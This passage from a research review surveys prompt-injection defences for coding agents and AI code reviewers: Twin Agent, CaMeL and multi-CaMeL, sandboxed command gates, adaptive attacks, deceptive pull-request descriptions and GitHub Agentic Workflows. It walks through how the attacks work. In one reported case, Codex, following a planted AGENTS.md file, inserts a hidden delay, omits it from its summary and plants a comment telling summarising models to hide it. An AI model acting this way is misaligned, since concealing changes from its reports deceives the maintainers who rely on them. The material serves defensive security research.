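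In addition to the length limit, a detector (a language model instructed to spot injections) screens every hint. The Safe Agent's prompt also contains a reminder to treat hints as background information, not as commands.

Hu and colleagues tested the design on 232 problems from SWE-bench Lite. They added an instruction to each bug report that told the agent to write a secret code to a new file or delete an existing one. They also used AgentDojo and 60 finance and customer-management tasks from a newer benchmark, DecodingTrust-Agent. Hints could be up to 200 characters long in AgentDojo and 100 elsewhere.

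| Benchmark and model | Arrangement | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Split, no communication | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
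| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

An agent that knows nothing about the bug report fixes no bugs, so a strict split is useless here. With hints, the Safe Agent fixed three more bugs than the undefended agent. A difference of three on 232 problems is noise, but the result makes a large loss in performance unlikely.

Twin Agent's utility on AgentDojo changed more within individual suites than overall. In the suite that simulates Slack, utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a loss of five of the 21 tasks, but Twin Agent completed six more tasks across the other three suites. Differences of this size, whether gains or losses, could be due to chance. CaMeL, the system that fixes its plan in advance and tracks where each value came from, was at a disadvantage because Hu and colleagues gave it three attempts to produce a working plan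 instead of the default ten, to save computing. They put its utility with ten attempts at about 35%, still far below that of the undefended agent.

All the attacks in the table are fixed texts. To test the design against an informed attacker, the researchers first used PAIR, a method in which one model repeatedly rewrites an attack based on how the target responds, to produce 20 hints meant to make the Safe Agent carry out the attacker's command. They then added text to the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy such a hint word for word, and it did so every time. In a single step, none of the 20 hints made the Safe Agent carry out the command. Over complete runs, hostile hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 problems, and in 11 of those the Safe Agent eventually did what the attacker wanted. The 4.7% success rate is these 11 problems out of all 232.

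Hu and colleagues reran the 11 cases in which the attack had succeeded, five times each, and it failed in all 55 reruns. They conclude that the original successes were random, which may be right, but they acknowledge that random successes still count. If every run carried the same 4.7% risk, the attack would fail in all 55 reruns about 7% of the time, so this result does not show that the risk is any lower.

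The researchers also varied the limit on hints from 50 to 200 characters. Longer hints raised both utility and attack success. The experiment is small, with 20 problems for utility and ten optimised attacks for each setting, so it supports the direction of the trade-off but not the choice of 100 characters. Running two agents cost about twice as much per problem as running one.

Hu and colleagues observed that attacks on the newest models tend to be long, and from this they assume that short injections fail. Their tests give the assumption some support but omit the hardest case for it, a series of hints that each look harmless and work together. They say such an attack was prohibitively expensive. The tests also didn't cover false information, since every attack on Twin Agent's code-fixing version was a request for an action unrelated to the bug. Hu and colleagues say the Safe Agent can usually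 check a hint against the code and find the real fault, but a hint that describes a plausible fault is harder to check than a request to delete a file.

### CaMeL when agents pass text to each other

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether CaMeL still protects a system in which one agent delegates work to others. They asked an orchestrating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. It could delegate to one agent that could query the applicant database and another that could send messages. All three ran CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as the model. When the researchers placed a hostile instruction in the database, the messaging agent sent the applicants' details to an outside email address as well as to the colleague.

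CaMeL worked as designed inside each agent. The database agent and the orchestrator both stored the query result in variables that their planners could not read. But the orchestrator inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They prove that any such system is vulnerable to it if one of its tools returns untrusted data and its agents can freely pass tool results to one another.

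The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction and data. The interpreter ensures that the instruction does not depend on any tool's output. The data travels in variables that the receiving planner cannot read, and it keeps a record of where it came from.

The researchers tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked runs for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. They turned off CaMeL's data policies, so the experiment covers only attacks that change which actions an agent takes, not attacks that corrupt the content of a permitted action.

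The averages also hide large differences between models. Without any defence, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. A defence tested only on GPT-5.5 could not have shown any benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 is not necessarily immune, because a stronger attack might well succeed. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded only 2.1% of the time, but the model completed just 27.8% of its legitimate tasks, so it may have been too weak to finish the attacker's task.

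### Checking commands before they run

Some trusted pipelines receive commands from the agent instead of patches or summaries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested such a system, assuming that the attacker controls everything the agent writes. An ordinary program, the gate, approves or refuses each command or structured request. A separate executor runs what the gate approves, and an auditor reviews the log. The tests included 117 workable attempts to get a forbidden action past the gate by expressing it in a different form.

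Without any checks, 98.3% of these attempts succeeded. A gate that matched text patterns reduced this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles and rules reduced it to 30.8%. Jing's headline result of 7.7% also required an operating-system sandbox, which limits the files a command can change whatever its wording.

Jing obtained that last figure by simulating the sandbox. When he ran the attacks against the real one, five of the 66 that could test it succeeded, or 7.6%. This agrees with the earlier figure only by coincidence, because the simulation had predicted 3.0% for the same 66 attacks, and none of the attacks predicted to succeed were among the five that did. One of the five deleted a file on a different disk volume, outside the area that the sandbox was supposed to protect.

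In a more reliable measurement, Jing ran 88 attacks with the real sandbox switched on and then off. The sandbox stopped 45 that ran without it, and no attack ran only with the sandbox on. This fits the set argument from the previous section. A gate that checks free-form commands has to cover every way of writing a forbidden one, while a sandbox restricts the effects directly.

Jing also tested attacks between approval and execution, using 31 cases in which the attacker altered an approved file or request, or forged or reused an approval. The system blocked 61.3% of them at first, and 90.3% once the executor compared the file's hash with the one the gate had recorded. The privileged job in the running example needs the same check so that it applies exactly the patch the validator accepted.

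The complete system also refused six of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), mostly because the gate and the sandbox allowed the agent to use different directories. Jing works alone and ran his own test cases on a single Windows computer, so these rates may not carry over to other systems.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Researchers wrote most of the attacks in these experiments without a particular defence in mind. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same practice once made injection filters and specially trained models look strong. Nasr and colleagues then tested twelve such defences with attacks tailored to each, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

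*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of attack. A language model writes an injection and is told only how often it worked. It then reasons about what sort of defence it might be facing and writes another, within a small number of attempts. PIGuard, a classifier trained to recognise injections, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model. The adaptive attacks weakened four of them, but not Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments.

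Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack they wrote by hand did no better, at 2.6%. They describe this as a single small data point from a weak model and one attack template.

Both results favour defences that restrict actions over those that judge text, because an attacker can reword an injection to get it past a classifier but can't use wording to add a forbidden call to a list of permitted ones. The advantage shrinks when the user's request is vague. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when users let the content determine the action than when they name the action themselves. "Fix the bug in this report" is nearly that vague, because almost any edit to the code could be a legitimate response.

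Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than the earlier calculation suggests, because it treated the attempts as independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The adaptive test of Twin Agent gave the attacker one run per problem, so its 4.7% success rate is also for a single attempt.

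### Does separation ruin utility?

A defence is of little use if it stops the agent from doing its job. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo hides this problem because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information, so a system that commits to a plan at the start scores better than it would in practice. Their benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub projects and daily life, averaging 7.1 steps against about 3.5 in AgentDojo. Every task requires replanning and contains at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first.

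CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost a great deal of utility on these tasks. Progent also did badly, because accurate rules are hard to write for a large set of tools. But some filters that don't change the agent's structure did no better. ProtectAI and PIGuard, both classifiers, brought utility close to zero because they classified helpful instructions as attacks. The difficulty therefore extends beyond separation. Any defence has to set a limit on how far third-party text may influence the agent, and the agent cannot finish these tasks without some of that influence.

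Stronger models seem to lose less performance under the restrictions. CaMeL cut utility on AgentDojo by half in the Twin Agent experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. In CaMeL's original evaluation, as cited by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, but used almost three times as many tokens. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar pattern on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered performance by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The extra rules of multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two.

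A loss of 13 points is still substantial, and better models may not remove all of it. A stronger planner writes better programs and anticipates more cases, but it cannot base its plan on information it is not allowed to see. The main comparison in *AgentDyn* used GPT-4o, a much older model, so it is unclear how much of the loss on those tasks comes from weak planning and how much from the missing information.

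How much performance is lost to separation also depends on what the separated agent has to know. Review scores and a list of time slots contain nearly everything the shopping and calendar agents need, and these agents performed as well as before. But a bug category and some line numbers leave out much of what a bug report explains, and the typed design produced a third fewer correct patches. Twin Agent avoided that loss by letting short pieces of free text through, which meant giving up the formal guarantee.

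None of these losses comes from taking away the agent's credentials. SWE-bench tasks require only a patch, so the 68.3% that Jacob and colleagues measured for their undefended agent is also the score for a plain hand-off, in which the agent reads the whole bug report. The drop to 45.0% comes from keeping the stranger's words away from the agent that writes the patch. Maintainers who want to avoid this drop can let the agent read everything, provided that they treat each patch as though the stranger had written it.

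## Experiments on the people and models that review artifacts

Maintainers who treat each patch as the stranger's own work still have to decide which patches to merge. A validator can't make that decision, so someone has to judge each patch, and projects increasingly have a language model review it first, partly because there are so many patches. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that monthly commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026, and that GitHub users now merge almost 130 million pull requests a month.

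### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of malicious pull requests and recorded in advance which flaw a reviewer should find in each. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 24 of the 31 it was given but identified the real flaw in only 16. In one pull request from a live project, users could supply the identifier of a saved run, and existing code did not check that the run belonged to their project. A reviewer blocked the change over an unrelated problem with how secrets appeared on screen, and fixing that problem would have left the vulnerability in place. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) considers an attacker who deliberately exploits this by using the reviewer's suggestions to write a revision that looks like a repair but is still exploitable.

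CodeRabbit had the most trouble noticing missing code. When the flaw was a missing check, it blocked nine of 14 pull requests but identified the flaw in three. It also identified none of the seven flaws whose evidence lay outside the files the patch changed.

Chen and colleagues wrote a reviewer, PRGuard, which proposes a specific flaw and uses a separate model call to check each premise against the repository. With DeepSeek v4-pro as its model, it identified 22 of the 31 flaws. The comparison probably favours PRGuard, since an earlier run of it had discovered twelve of the 31. On 63 malicious pull requests that exclude those twelve, it blocked 78% with DeepSeek and 68% with GPT-5.5. It also blocked 8% and 10%, respectively, of 50 harmless pull requests.

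False alarms were far more common when models judged whole files. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) tested six models on 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones. With a neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files and 88.0% of the repaired ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 68.4% of each, so its verdicts did not help tell the two groups apart. A repaired file can still contain a different bug, and a manual check of 240 alarms on repaired files found that a quarter pointed to real defects.

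### False claims in descriptions and comments

A model that reviews a patch is as exposed to prompt injection as the agent that wrote it, because both must read the attacker's text. But a false statement about the code can be enough to mislead the reviewer, so an attacker often doesn't need to inject an instruction.

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) reversed real security fixes to put old vulnerabilities back, then presented the changes with 15 kinds of cover story. They kept about 1,000 pull requests that had fooled at least one of two small models and gave them to eight reviewer models, whose instructions did not mention security. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more under every kind of story. The other five rejected fewer than 40% under the most effective kinds, although two of the five were the models used for screening, so the selection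 was biased against them. The benchmark scores reviewers only on malicious pull requests, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

The most effective stories made claims that the reviewer could not check, such as that the team had approved the change in an earlier discussion. Reviewers were better at catching claims they could compare with the patch, such as a mention of tests that were not in it. When GLM-5 accepted a change because of a supposed earlier approval, it rejected the identical code under other stories in more than 80% of cases.

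Alexopoulos and colleagues reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities into private copies of 20 projects that use either Claude Code or CodeRabbit for review. The attacker used a language model to write a persuasive description for each patch and revise it after every rejection, up to ten times.

| What the reviewer received | Accepted by Claude Code (of 17) | Accepted by CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
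| The patch with a bare list of changed files | 1 | 3 |
| The patch with a persuasive description | 8 | 7 |
| The same, after up to ten revisions | 17 | 15 |
| The accepted patches without description, commit message or comments | 1 | 3 |

For one authorisation flaw, the description included a mock mathematical proof that a bypass was impossible, and the reviewer rated the change's security ten out of ten. Each attempt cost less than $2. When the researchers resubmitted the accepted pull requests, Claude Code accepted them in 76% of reruns and CodeRabbit in 66%. Fixed templates, such as a claim that an expert had written the code, helped in only one of 264 tests, and that success did not repeat. Testing only with templates would have made both reviewers look robust, just as fixed attacks made the injection filters in the previous section look stronger than they were.

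Comments inside the code work in a similar way. In *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), a model added comments with false assurances to code that could crash by using an empty memory reference. With up to 60 attempts per flaw, it got more than 90% of 125 such flaws past each of four detectors, which had all caught them without the comments. Comments citing invented results from security tools were among the most persuasive. The detectors ran on older or small models, the largest being GPT-4o, so stronger reviewers may be harder to fool.

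Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that telling the reviewer to ignore such claims gave limited protection. Using a separate model call to analyse the code without its comments, or filtering out claims that could not be verified against the code, worked much better.

Making the reviewer more suspicious doesn't solve the problem either. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed eight models identical code while varying the stated author, the task wording and the result of an earlier scan. For each percentage point that detections rose, false alarms rose by about one point. The context changed how readily a model called code vulnerable, but not how well it distinguished vulnerable from safe code.

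### Descriptions written by the producer

A pull request's description comes from the same producer as the patch, so if an attacker controls the producer, a reassuring description is no evidence that the patch is safe. Even an honest producer may write a poor description. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark for mismatches between commit messages and code, lists messages that omit, exaggerate or misstate a change. Its example of the danger is a real commit that added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which contained a hidden back door.

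NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how an attacker can corrupt both a patch and its summary. AGENTS.md is a file of project instructions that OpenAI's Codex and similar agents trust. NVIDIA's red team made a software library that wrote its own version of this file when it ran inside Codex's container. A developer then asked Codex to change a greeting in a small program. Following the planted file, Codex also added a five-minute delay to the program and left it out of the pull request's summary. It then added a code comment with an instruction for any model summarising the code not to mention the delay. The attack worked even though the container had no internet access, because the delay left the container as part of the patch.

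OpenAI replied that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. This is a reasonable point about access, because the library was already running code in the build environment, and a hostile library can also do harm whenever the finished program calls it. But if the maintainers discover the bad library and remove it, the delay stays in their own source code, under a commit message that describes something else.

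The trusted pipeline can rely less on the producer's account by computing some facts itself, such as which files changed and whether the patch adds a dependency. A separate model could also write the summary from the patch alone, though comments like the one in NVIDIA's test target such a model. In the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, removing the description, commit message and comments restored both reviewers' original performance. Without that text, however, the reviewer has no explanation of what the change is for.

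### What people miss

The evidence on human reviewers is thinner and mostly older. Melo and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, in which Paul and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to miss vulnerabilities when a change covered more files and directories. They also cite a 2024 study by Charoenwet and colleagues, which found that developers acknowledged reviewers' security concerns but often did not fix the problems. In one case, a developer dismissed a concern about leaking sensitive data by saying the design was deliberate. Cover stories can evidently work on people too. In 2021, University of Minnesota researchers also got some deliberately flawed patches past Linux kernel reviewers by presenting them as legitimate contributions.

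None of the 2026 experiments described here gave the same malicious pull requests to people. Alexopoulos and colleagues expect their artificial descriptions to make a human reviewer suspicious, but they did not test this. They note that people have one advantage, since an attacker cannot rehearse against a private copy of the maintainer.

These studies also don't measure how AI-written summaries affect a maintainer's decision. A summary that calls a patch safe could anchor the maintainer's judgment, as random numbers did in a classic psychology experiment that Shahriar and colleagues describe. People who had seen the number 65 estimated that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while those who had seen 10 estimated 25%. That task is very different from reviewing a patch, so applying the result to maintainers is an extrapolation.

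False alarms add to the maintainer's workload. If one pull request in a thousand is malicious, and a model blocks 78% of malicious pull requests and 8% of harmless ones, as PRGuard did with DeepSeek, then out of 10,000 pull requests it would block about eight malicious ones and 800 harmless ones. A maintainer would have to examine about a hundred blocked pull requests to find one attack, and could easily start overriding the model out of habit. The harmless pull requests in PRGuard's test were all security fixes, so ordinary changes may cause fewer false alarms. But even if the model blocked only 1% of harmless pull requests, it would block about 13 of them for every malicious one.

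### Reviewers that can run code

A deceived reviewer with access to a shell can do much more harm than giving a wrong verdict. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a demonstration in which Claude Code and Codex ran an attacker's program while checking third-party code for security problems. They added a disguised malicious program to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up locations. The library's documentation presented the program as part of the project's own security checks. They then asked each agent to test the library's security.

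Both agents were in a mode that lets them run commands without the user's approval when a classifier judges the commands safe. They found the documentation, inspected the program, judged it harmless and ran it on the host machine. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and the same attack worked on Codex with GPT-5.5. The request for "security testing" arguably invited the agents to run something, so the result may not apply when agents are asked only to read the code. Still, the agents had been asked to find out whether the library could be trusted, and they ran part of it before they had a sound answer.

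The AI Now Institute concludes that nobody should use an agent that reads untrusted data if it can execute arbitrary code or reach critical systems, or if its output informs security-critical decisions. The last condition would rule out most use of models to review patches. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI draws a narrower conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He blames the common practice of combining untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process with only a classifier as protection, and recommends separating them.

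The demonstration supports Mahammadli's remedy, at least for the harm it showed, that a reviewer should have no powers beyond returning a verdict. If the reviewer has no shell, credentials or network access, and can return only "approve" or "reject" with a line number, an attacker who controls it completely can only make it return a wrong verdict. PRGuard comes close to this design. It reads a frozen copy of the repository, never runs the code, and does not let a pull request direct it to anything on the network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an injection could still bias its judgement. If the maintainers also want test results, the isolated test job can supply them.

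The design also has to limit what the reviewing model's verdict can do. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, the tool for approving a pull request also merged it, so a wrong approval changed the repository directly. Maintainers can avoid this by letting the model block patches but not merge them. A deceived model then leaves the project no worse off than having no reviewer, as long as the maintainer reads approved patches just as carefully. The model's written comments also call for caution, because they can carry the attacker's claims to the maintainer or another agent.

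### Fixed checks and judgement

Deterministic checks include validators, tests and static analysers (tools that search code for known kinds of error without running it). A judged check relies on a model or a person to read and assess the artifact. Examples are the model that screened Twin Agent's hints and the threat-detection job in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. The two kinds of check suit different questions.

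| Question about a patch | Deterministic check | Judged check |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stay within the permitted directories? | Decides exactly, if it resolves paths correctly | Adds nothing |
| Is it the same patch that the maintainer approved? | Decides exactly, by comparing hashes | Unreliable for small differences |
| Does it directly call a forbidden function? | Decides reliably from the parsed code | Usually notices, but may accept an excuse |
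| Does it leave out a check that the program needs? | Only if someone has written a suitable rule or test | Sometimes, with misses and false alarms |
| Is it a sensible way to fix the bug? | Cannot decide beyond what the tests cover | Can decide, if the reviewer understands the project |

Chen and colleagues also ran CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, with its standard security rules. These rules applied to 21 of the 31 malicious pull requests that CodeRabbit had reviewed, and CodeQL found none of the intended flaws. Static analysers do better on errors with a well-defined pattern. Wu and Nita-Rotaru note that conventional analysers can still catch the flaws that their comments hid from language models, because comments do not change how a program runs.

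In the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, the only patch that CodeRabbit never accepted contained a call that executes text as code. CodeRabbit flagged that call after every revision, whatever the description claimed. Flagging the call on sight worked better here than a more open-minded assessment would have.

But a deterministic check can work as written and still give the wrong answer if it tests the wrong property. CodeRabbit checked whether a web page made user-supplied text safe before displaying it by searching the source for the function that does this. The attacker's model put the function's name in a comment, the search found it there, and CodeRabbit approved the still-vulnerable page. The search treated the name's presence in the file as evidence that the program called the function. A check of the parsed program, which excludes comments, would not have counted that mention.

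Adding more reviewers helps only to the extent that they miss different things. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a reviewer misses the flaw in a hostile patch *x*. If *k* reviewers have the same *m* and judge each patch independently, the share of hostile patches that all of them miss is

E[ *m*(*X*)ᵏ ] ≥ ( E[ *m*(*X*) ] )ᵏ,

where E is the average over hostile patches *X*. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of them. If every patch is equally hard, three reviewers together miss 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the same 30% of patches fool every reviewer and the rest fool none, three reviewers still miss 30%. An attacker who knows the blind spot can write only patches that fall into it, and then all of them get through.

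Language models seem to share some blind spots. All eight models that Shahriar and colleagues tested found fewer vulnerabilities when the task was worded reassuringly than when it was worded alarmingly, and the AI Now attack on Claude Code also worked unchanged on Codex. But models also differ in what they miss. When Melo and colleagues used an emotional appeal as the cover story, Grok Code Fast rejected 10% of the malicious pull requests and DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%. Adding a second model from another developer may help against some cover stories, but if either model can block a patch, maintainers also get false alarms from both.

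Adding a reviewer that works from different evidence is safer. The description does not affect a static analyser, a model that reads the code without comments, or tests that the maintainers wrote and the patch cannot alter. These reviewers can still share a weakness if each looks at one patch at a time. *PRWeaver* (2026) studies attacks divided among several pull requests that each look plausible alone, and reports that most model reviewers compare a single pull request with the current state of the repository. To catch such an attack, a reviewer would also need the history of earlier changes and a reason to connect them.

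## A deployed design in detail: GitHub Agentic Workflows

A project can use GitHub Agentic Workflows to get the hand-off from the running example without building it. The system runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, the service that builds and tests projects on GitHub's virtual machines, and uses separate jobs to perform the agents' writes. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that GitHub opened the system to every repository on github.com on 28 October 2026.

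It is also the most fully documented deployment of the idea. The central document is GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft whose version 1.29.8 is dated 1 October. The specification is good evidence of what the engineers intended, and outsiders can check it for gaps in the design. It cannot show that the running code follows the design, and it contains no measured attack success rates.

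### Compiling the workflow

A workflow begins as a Markdown file, with settings at the top and plain-English instructions for the agent below them. For the running example, the settings might be:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [labeled]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
tools:
  github:
    min-integrity: none
network:
  allowed: [defaults, python]
safe-outputs:
  allowed-domains: [github.com]
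  add-comment:
    max: 1
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1
    base-branch: main
    allowed-files: ["src/**", "tests/**"]
```

This workflow starts when a maintainer labels a bug report. The agent can read code and issues. It can request one comment and one pull request against the main branch, with changes in two directories.

The `min-integrity` line turns off a filter. According to GitHub's FAQ, the system by default hides content in public repositories from the agent unless an owner, member or collaborator wrote it. The filter would hide the stranger's bug report, along with any injection in it. A workflow that tidies documentation can keep the filter, but one that fixes strangers' bugs can't, so the rest of the design has to handle hostile text.

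A compiler turns the file into a conventional Actions workflow, called the lock file. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler rejects invalid settings and pins each reusable action to an exact version, so that the action's owner cannot later change the code that runs. In strict mode, it also refuses write permissions for the agent job and wildcards in the network allowlist. The system stores a hash of the settings and checks it before execution to catch tampering. The English instructions load only at run time, so anyone who can edit them can change the agent's task without recompiling, but cannot change its permissions.

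### The agent job

The agent runs in a job with read-only access to the repository. Before it sees the bug report, the system normalises unusual characters, converts HTML tags to harmless text and cuts off anything beyond half a megabyte. These steps do not remove an injection written in ordinary English.

GitHub's page on permissions lists two exceptions to the read-only rule. `copilot-requests: write` lets the workflow call GitHub's Copilot models with its built-in token, and `id-token: write` lets it request a short-lived identity token for a cloud provider. Neither setting allows changes to the repository. But if the cloud provider grants that identity write access to a storage account, and a compromised agent can obtain the token, the agent can write to that account without going through the validator. The running example does not need `id-token`.

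The agent's container sends all its web traffic through a proxy with a domain allowlist. In the configuration above, `defaults` covers basic services such as certificates, and `python` covers the Python package registries. The allowlist limits where the agent can connect but not what it sends there, so data could leak through a permitted site that accepts uploads.

Coding agents also need the compilers and tools installed on the host machine, so GitHub exposes part of the host's file system inside the container. Its two accounts of this differ. According to *Under the hood*, GitHub mounts the whole file system read-only and covers selected paths with empty layers. According to *Security Architecture*, it mounts only some system directories read-only and gives the agent read and write access to the host's home and temporary directories. The difference matters because home directories often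 contain credentials.

The agent needs to call a language model, which normally requires an API key. GitHub keeps the key in a separate proxy container and routes the agent's model traffic through it. GitHub's project page says that the agent never sees the authentication tokens and "cannot leak them". This protects the key from theft but not from misuse. *Security Architecture* warns maintainers not to rely on the proxy to authenticate code already running in the agent's container. A malicious package installed by the agent might therefore send its own requests through the proxy and use up the project's model budget.

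The agent job does not receive repository secrets unless the workflow's author passes them in. For a public repository with no added secrets, *H*(*S*) in the earlier leakage formula is close to zero, because the agent can read almost nothing that an attacker couldn't already see. Withholding secrets protects confidentiality better than any later filter on the agent's output.

### Requests and artifacts

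When the agent has a fix, it requests a pull request by calling a tool over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The tool is a small server that runs in its own container, still within the agent job. It checks the request and adds it to a file as a single line of JSON:

```json
{"type":"create_pull_request","title":"Handle empty dates on import","body":"Fixes the crash described in this issue.","branch":"fix-empty-dates"}
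```

The server accepts this request because it has the required title and body and no undeclared fields. Now suppose a compromised agent wants GitHub to merge its pull request automatically:

```json
{"type":"create_pull_request","title":"Handle empty dates on import","body":"Fixes the crash described in this issue.","auto_merge":true}
```

The format for this request has no `auto_merge` field, so the server returns an "Invalid params" error and records nothing. This early check mainly helps honest agents correct mistakes while they are still running. A compromised agent might try to bypass the server and write the line directly into the file, so GitHub requires the privileged job to repeat the checks and not to pass undeclared fields to the code that carries out the request.

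Once the agent finishes, its job uploads the file of requests and the patch to GitHub's artifact storage, and later jobs download them. The specification forbids sending requests to the privileged job through environment variables, network connections or a shared file system. GitHub's stated reason is that artifact storage provides evidence of tampering, audit logs and access control, which the alternatives lack.

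In the running example, each alternative to an uploaded artifact carries risks. If the two jobs shared a directory, a compromised agent could replace the patch after the validator had checked it, as in some of Jing's attacks, or leave links that led the privileged job to other files. Over a network connection, the agent could send malformed messages to the privileged job and adjust them based on the responses, much as a compromised OpenSSH child could with its monitor. Environment variables configure many programs, so hostile text in one might change what the privileged job runs. The agent can't alter an artifact once it is uploaded, and investigators can later compare the artifact with what the pipeline did.

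The tamper evidence can reveal only changes made to the file after the upload, and a compromised agent would already have chosen everything in the file by then.

### The threat-detection job

Before the system writes anything, a separate job downloads the requests, the patch and the original prompt. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the job looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. By default, a language model with security instructions does the checking. It returns only a pass or a fail, and the job has no write permissions.

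The detector normally uses the same AI engine as the agent, so both may miss the same problems. It also has access only to the artifacts, not the live repository, which makes it harder to detect flaws whose evidence is in files the patch does not touch. CodeRabbit missed every flaw of this kind in the test by Chen and colleagues. Maintainers can add conventional scanners to the job, such as Semgrep for dangerous code patterns and TruffleHog for secrets.

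*Security Architecture* says a failed verdict stops the workflow before any write. In the specification, GitHub also defines a warn mode, in which the consequence depends on the kind of request. A flagged comment or pull request still appears, but under a prominent caution notice. A request to push to an existing pull request's branch becomes a new pull request. Warn mode blocks merges, label changes and other actions that leave no text for a person to review.

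Warn mode suits pull requests because a maintainer can read the notice before merging. It suits comments less well because, if the detector finds a secret in a comment on a public issue, the system still publishes the secret along with the warning. Comments and pull requests also go ahead, with a different notice, when the detector fails, so an attacker who can't deceive the detector might try to crash it.

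### The seven validation steps

The privileged job takes each request through seven steps in a fixed order. The last step calls GitHub's programming interface (API), and it runs only if the first six succeed.

Schema validation checks the request against the permitted fields and their types. It stops the `auto_merge` request and anything else with the wrong structure, but titles and bodies can still contain any text.

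The job then counts the requests of each type. If a run requests two comments and the limit is one, the job rejects both, because completing only part of a batch might leave things in an inconsistent state. Most types have a default limit of one, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, but by default a run can close ten pull requests and create any number of code-scanning alerts. GitHub applies the limits to each run separately and does not coordinate between runs, so they do not cap the total across many bug reports.

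Sanitisation rewrites text instead of rejecting it. It removes zero-width characters and HTML comments, which could hide an instruction from human readers but not from a language model. It disables slash commands, which can trigger other automation, and mentions of people the workflow has no permission to notify. It also replaces links that use unusual protocols. Text inside code blocks passes through unchanged, as do ordinary sentences, including bad advice and injections in plain English.

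Link filtering checks web addresses against a list of allowed domains. If the list contains only `github.com`, the job replaces a link to a phishing site with a short notice. The filter also blocks a familiar way of leaking data, in which an image's address contains a secret and the reader's browser sends that address to the attacker's server when it loads the image. But a link to a malicious repository on github.com gets through. If the maintainers leave out the list, the specification's default is to filter no domains.

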